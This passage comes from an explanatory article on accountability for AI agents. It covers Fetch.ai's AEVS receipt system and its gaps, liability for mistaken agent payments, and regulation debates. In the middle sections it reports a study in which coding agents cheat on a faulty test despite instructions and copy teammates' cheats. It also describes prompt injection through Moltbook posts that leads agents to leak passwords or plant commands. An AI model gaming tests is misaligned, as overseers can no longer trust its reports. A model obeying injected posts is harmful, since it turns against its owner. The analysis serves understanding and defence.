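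An agent may also leave no receipt, because if the AEVS credentials are missing or invalid, the software logs a warning and the agent carries on unrecorded, according to *AEVS SDK*, the software's download page for developers. Fetch.ai evidently decided that a record-keeping fault should not stop a customer's agent. This makes sense for an agent that looks up the weather, but many businesses would rather have an agent that issues refunds stop until somebody fixes the fault. A missing receipt also doesn't prove that the agent did nothing, since anyone who can remove the credentials can switch off the recording.

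AEVS so far covers only tool calls made through LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to tools. It doesn't cover Fetch.ai's own software library for agents. A message from one agent to another also isn't a tool call in itself, so the two friends' agents could have agreed on the wrong evening without leaving any receipt of the conversation.

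Fetch.ai describes the system as "tamper-evident, not tamper-proof". It helps people detect changes to a receipt after the software creates it, but it doesn't protect a computer that an attacker already controls. According to Fetch.ai's *Security Policy*, the software is designed to trust the process it runs in. An attacker inside that process could send the $142 to their own account and have the software record a refund to user_91, with a valid signature and an intact chain.

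Even a true receipt doesn't show whether the agent was supposed to act. In August, Fortune (2026) gave the example of someone who asks an agent to find a shirt, but not to buy it, and then discovers a charge. The payment records don't connect the charge to the task. An AEVS receipt wouldn't either, because it contains the inputs to the payment tool, not the user's original request. The AEVS team acknowledged on Product Hunt that AEVS doesn't capture an agent's reasons. One commenter there, who runs a tool for monitoring advertising accounts, argued that when an action moves money, holding it for approval would be more useful than proving it afterwards. The team called this "worth exploring".

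### Whether the receipts are on a blockchain

Miller reports that AEVS puts its receipts on-chain, but the documentation describes signatures, a hash chain and a service on Fetch.ai's servers, and doesn't mention a blockchain. The confusion is understandable because Fetch.ai runs a blockchain, and "chain", "anchor" and "explorer" are common blockchain terms. In AEVS, however, the chain is the series of receipts, the anchor is its starting point, and the explorer is a website for searching the company's records. The documentation is almost certainly right, since Fetch.ai would have every reason to advertise it if AEVS used a blockchain. But the server code isn't public, so outsiders can't rule out that the company also copies something to one.

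The difference matters most to someone who doesn't trust Fetch.ai. The company stores the receipts and apparently controls the key behind the public signature. It could therefore replace a receipt, recompute the later fingerprints and sign them all again, and only a customer who had kept copies would notice. There is no sign that it has done so. But the "independent" checking that Fetch.ai advertises is independent of the agent's owner, not of Fetch.ai.

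Fetch.ai could fix this without publishing anyone's data. *Execution receipts for AI agents*, a proposal on a forum for Ethereum developers, keeps the receipts off the blockchain and records only one fingerprint of them there. Anyone with the receipts could recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the recorded one. IETF's *AIVS* (2026), a draft format for audit records, puts a session's records in an archive file that an auditor could examine without relying on the vendor's website.

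### Who pays for a recorded mistake

Suppose the refund should have gone to user_19, and AEVS correctly recorded a payment to user_91. If the inputs on the receipt name user_91, the mistake happened before the agent called the tool; if they name user_19, it happened in the payment system. Either way, a person or a company has to bear the loss. Solicitors Journal explains that an agent has no legal personality, so it can't own property or be held liable.

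Fetch.ai's contract puts most of the risk on the user. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), which cover ASI:One and Agentverse, users accept liability for all activity under their accounts and use the services at their "sole risk". The terms date from May 2025, seven months before the dinner payment, so they weren't written with it in mind. They also forbid customers to use the services "in an automated manner", which is odd for a company that sells autonomous agents. The *Agent Platform Terms of Use* from Circle, the company behind USDC, also make users "fully responsible" for what their agents do.

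Terms like these don't settle every case, because payment law can override a contract. In Britain, for example, there is a scheme to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into authorising a payment. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) points out that it fits agents badly. If a fraudster deceives the agent instead, the payment may still count as authorised, although the customer never made a judgement about it. In July 2026 the British government asked in a consultation whether the rules on consent and liability need to change for payments by agents, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*

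Fortune (2026) reported in June that American businesses also had no standard for purchases the user didn't intend, and were negotiating liability with one another case by case. A shop may end up paying regardless of its terms, since a loyal customer whose agent orders the wrong blazer will probably expect a refund. The researchers Lichtenberg cites argue that nobody currently has to repay the user who lost $10,000. According to Fortune, the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July, would generally require agents with authority to act for users to keep real-time records. Those records would give courts better evidence, and the requirement would give Fetch.ai a larger market for AEVS.

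Sheikh doesn't appear to have said who should pay when an agent makes a mistake, beyond his general view that existing commercial law is enough. It probably is enough for the refund, because the business chose to use the agent and would normally be responsible for its errors. It is harder to say who should pay in the dinner example. One friend's agent might give the wrong evening, and the other friend's agent might then pay a deposit that the restaurant won't return. The friend who paid did nothing wrong, and the other may not have known that her agent was making plans. Fetch.ai supplied both agents, but under its terms the two friends would probably have to settle it between themselves.

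## Risks from many interacting agents, and how Sheikh would regulate them

A wallet limit can cap a traveller's loss when one agent pays the wrong hotel, but limits and badges do less when thousands of agents share a fault or copy each other's harmful behaviour. Sheikh has discussed these dangers only in short interview answers, and he seems to worry more about who controls AI than about what agents do to one another.

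### What Sheikh said in 2024 and 2025

On the podcast Epicenter in March 2024, Sheikh responded to the objection that agents could get hacked. He said that "every agent will have to be hacked", and compared this to breaking into every wallet that makes a transaction. In other words, a system of many separate agents has no central target for an attacker.

Epicenter also listed the "AI alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want, among the episode's topics. A month later, on the podcast Thinking Crypto, Sheikh described a version of it. He imagined a self-learning AI that "builds the wrong model in itself" while a single company controls it and "nobody can see it". He said Google's picture software had already gone wrong without anyone at Google intending it. He also named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how an AI might escape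 human control, as his favourite.

Sheikh proposed that the system record its training data and its agents' actions on-chain, so that "the regulator can come and monitor all the time". That might help people notice a badly aligned system, but it wouldn't give the system better goals. He admitted that using a blockchain this way was still "too cumbersome". When CoinDesk asked him that year to name the biggest risk in AI, he replied "non inclusion and corporate control".

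In June 2025 Benzinga asked Sheikh whether agents would soon form collectives or DAOs, organisations that keep their rules and money in programs on a blockchain. "I don't think that will happen," he said, calling the idea a story that people in crypto use to raise money. He also saw "no need" to worry much about regulating agents. In Benzinga's paraphrase, he thought existing e-commerce rules were enough for bookings and payments, warned against connecting agents to power or medical systems, and wanted autonomy to grow in small steps. He doesn't seem to have revised these views in public since, although new evidence on several of them appeared in 2026.

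### Hacking agents one at a time

Suppose 1,000 people each have an agent with $200 in its wallet, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any one of them. If each agent fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is *p*ⁿ, which here is 0.01 to the power of 1,000, or effectively zero. The attacker would get into about ten agents and steal about $2,000, and would hardly ever get into more than 25. So if agents are independent, Sheikh is right that nobody could empty all the wallets, though robbing ten may still be worthwhile for the attacker.

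Now suppose all 1,000 agents use the same software library, and there is a chance *q* of 0.1% that an attacker finds a flaw in it that opens every one of them. The chance that all fail becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ ≈ *q*,

or one in a thousand. The average number of hacked agents rises only from 10 to 11, so anyone who watched the average would hardly notice the difference. But a loss of the full $200,000 has gone from practically impossible to merely unlikely.

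Fetch.ai's agents share some parts. Many run on the company's software library, and they find each other through the Almanac. In 2024 Sheikh wanted his alliance's blockchain to become "the coordination chain for AI", which would add another shared part. Secret keys have to be stolen one by one, as with wallets, but a thief who finds a flaw in the library, or a prompt injection that works on the language model behind the agents, can send the same attack to all of them.

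Sheikh gave a better answer on a Solana Foundation podcast, although he was asked about unregulated AI. According to Solana Compass' *Does the Internet Really Need Blockchain-Powered AI?*, he said that a user who finds a model biased "can always change to another supplier". Using different models also limits the effect of shared faults. If the 1,000 agents were spread evenly over four models, a flaw in one model would affect only 250 of them. There may not be many more models to choose from, since Sheikh predicted on Thinking Crypto that building the largest models would be "a game of three or four people".

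### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents can also go wrong together without an attacker. Vaid (2026), a Harvard Business School researcher, tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* with 17 experiments on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions before running them. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

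Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task properly. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, in which an automatic check marked code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

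Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and none of it was labelled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds on one problem, but there were no cheats among the 3,055 submissions on the other, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

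Verified identity would have changed very little, because these teams had no impostors and each piece of code was already credited to a teammate in the record. In one experiment, Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, and the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Crediting the same cheat to a teammate whose work had passed made no further difference. A badge could do harm if it made a cheat look legitimate. On Agentverse, successful tasks help an agent's ranking, so a cheat that fools the automatic evaluation could also raise the cheater's ranking.

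The results raise a problem for Sheikh's plan to keep everything visible on a blockchain. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. The rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it later cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats would stop the spread, but a blockchain is designed to make removal very hard. If trading agents learn from a public ledger of other agents' dealings, they will see any new trick that the ledger reveals to a regulator.

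Warnings worked better, if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. In a separate team experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. Identity could help here because a hotel's agent might post false warnings about a competitor, so other agents need to know who is behind a warning before they act on it.

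These percentages probably don't carry over to hotels and restaurants. All the tasks were programming problems, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and booking agents rarely see each other's marked work. Models also differ a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, which is another argument for using a variety of models. But the study does make Sheikh's dismissal of collectives less reassuring. Vaid's agents had no organisation or common funds, yet seeing six neighbours' work was enough to spread the cheating.

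### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where only AI agents may post, while people watch. It launched on 28 January 2026 and soon had more than 1.5 million agents, according to IBM. It was built for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can act on its owner's computer. Meta later bought the site, as IBM's *AI code security* reported.

Seven months after Sheikh called the problem imaginary, Moltbook brought together a very large number of agents, many with access to their owners' files and accounts. Among other things, the agents invented Crustafarianism, a religion based on the site's lobster mascot, which does little to show that agent collectives have a purpose. Moltbook also wasn't a DAO, so it doesn't refute his prediction.

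Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* explains the danger. An owner joined Moltbook by adding a line to the agent's list of recurring tasks, telling it to fetch the latest posts and respond. The agent then did so every 30 minutes to four hours, usually with nobody watching. OpenClaw had no check against prompt injection, so a malicious post could get the agent to send out its owner's passwords or copy a command into its own task list. The agent would then treat that command as its owner's, even if the site had deleted the post.

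Weak identity made this worse. The security company Irregular calls the feed "unauthenticated", meaning an agent couldn't check who was behind a post. If the site had verified owners, an agent could have limited its reading to posts from people its owner knew. The site could also have banned a person instead of an account, and one person would have had a harder time posing as a thousand agents.

Other weaknesses would have remained. An attacker who hijacks a verified agent can post under its real name. A flaw in the site could expose every connected agent at once, as in the calculation with the shared library. Whoever runs the site, or breaks into the operator's account, could send new instructions to all of them. Irregular recommends signatures for the tools that agents install, but warns that harmless actions by properly signed tools can still combine to cause harm. Its other proposals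 don't depend on knowing who wrote a post. Owners could run the agent in a sealed-off part of the computer, give it passwords that soon expire, and have it ask before doing anything sensitive. Like Fetch.ai's spending limits, these measures reduce what a fooled agent can do.

### Tracing and cutting off a bad agent

Much of this evidence shows that identity does little to prevent harm. The best reply in Sheikh's favour is that, as with the Hotel Aurora, nobody can do much about a bad agent without knowing whose it is. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, develops this case in a November 2024 interview, AXRP's *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*. He and the host compare agent IDs to licence plates, which let the police find a driver who has caused a crash, even though they don't make anyone drive well.

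If a post on Moltbook carried a worm (a malicious message that makes each agent pass it on), the authorities could use the ID to trace the post to an agent and take that agent offline. Chan would also like an ID to include a history of incidents, so that other agents can refuse to deal with one that has a bad record, even if it ignores every rule.

This defence can be too slow. On Moltbook, a malicious post could reach most active agents within four hours, and banning its author afterwards would not remove what the post had added to the agents' task lists. Chan proposes separate channels for agents, which people could shut down in an emergency without cutting off everyone else's internet. For example, a booking site might have one entrance for agents and another for human customers, and close the agents' entrance during an attack.

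Chan doesn't expect any of this to replace work on the agents themselves. He wants several imperfect layers of protection, because developers may skip safety measures to compete and a well-behaved agent may act differently in a new situation. He also warns that if every agent had a kill switch linked to its ID, a government might misuse it, and the switch would be hard to remove once companies had built it in. Sheikh's worry about corporate control applies here too, since whoever runs the main registry of agents can decide which ones can trade.

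### Whether agents need rules of their own

Sheikh's view of regulation is sensible for a single booking. A hotel that takes money for a room that doesn't exist has broken the law whether a person or an agent made the booking. Special rules would also cost small developers more than large ones and might soon be out of date. Industry panellists quoted in Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus* agreed at least in part. They preferred voluntary standards to regulation from above, although one also called for "guardrails" set jointly by government and business.

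But consumer law mainly protects buyers from sellers, and the harms in this section often fall on other people. When ten garages' price cuts fill one street with cars, all the sales are lawful, and the residents have no contract with anyone. The owner of a hijacked agent may not have bought anything from the person who wrote the malicious post. Hacking is already a crime, but that is of little use if nobody can find the hacker, which is why Chan thinks legislation might require IDs. He notes that the EU's AI Act already requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and he reads this as support for some form of agent ID.

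Another argument for specific rules is that customers can't judge agents for themselves. Jennifer Tang says in the Institute for Security and Technology's *From Capability to Trust* that most tools for checking an agent's trustworthiness are still quite technical, and that leaving the job to consumers "is not sustainable". This also weakens Sheikh's advice to change models if one seems biased, because users first have to notice the bias. Financial regulators are having a similar argument. Disrupts' *Singapore FinTech Festival* (2026) reports that people at a Singapore conference in November disagreed about how much authority agents should have.

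Sheikh's warning about power and medical systems is hard to reconcile with his view that existing rules are enough. E-commerce law doesn't stop a hospital from giving an agent access to patient records. Either he trusts hospitals and power companies to limit agents' access voluntarily, or he needs a rule that e-commerce law doesn't contain. The warning is a good one, because damage such as a hospital record altered by an agent, an example Fortune used, is harder to contain than a chatbot's wrong answer.

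Sheikh has not always treated specific rules as a burden, either. He told Thinking Crypto that Fetch.ai had moved its crypto operations to Dubai, which was more welcoming and had regulation for the industry, and that its foundation had started in Singapore because the rules on issuing tokens were clearer there. Clear rules for agents might attract businesses in the same way, particularly those that now hesitate because they don't know who would pay for a mistake.

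Chan's plan for introducing such rules is close to Sheikh's small steps. Chan would start with a bare identifier that reveals nothing about the user. If agents often got around their limits, he would add the name of someone accountable and a list of the tools the agent can use. The plans differ mainly in who decides when to take the next step. Sheikh would apparently leave this to the companies that build and use agents. But a company that sees a rival give its agents more freedom will be tempted to do the same, whether or not the last step went well.
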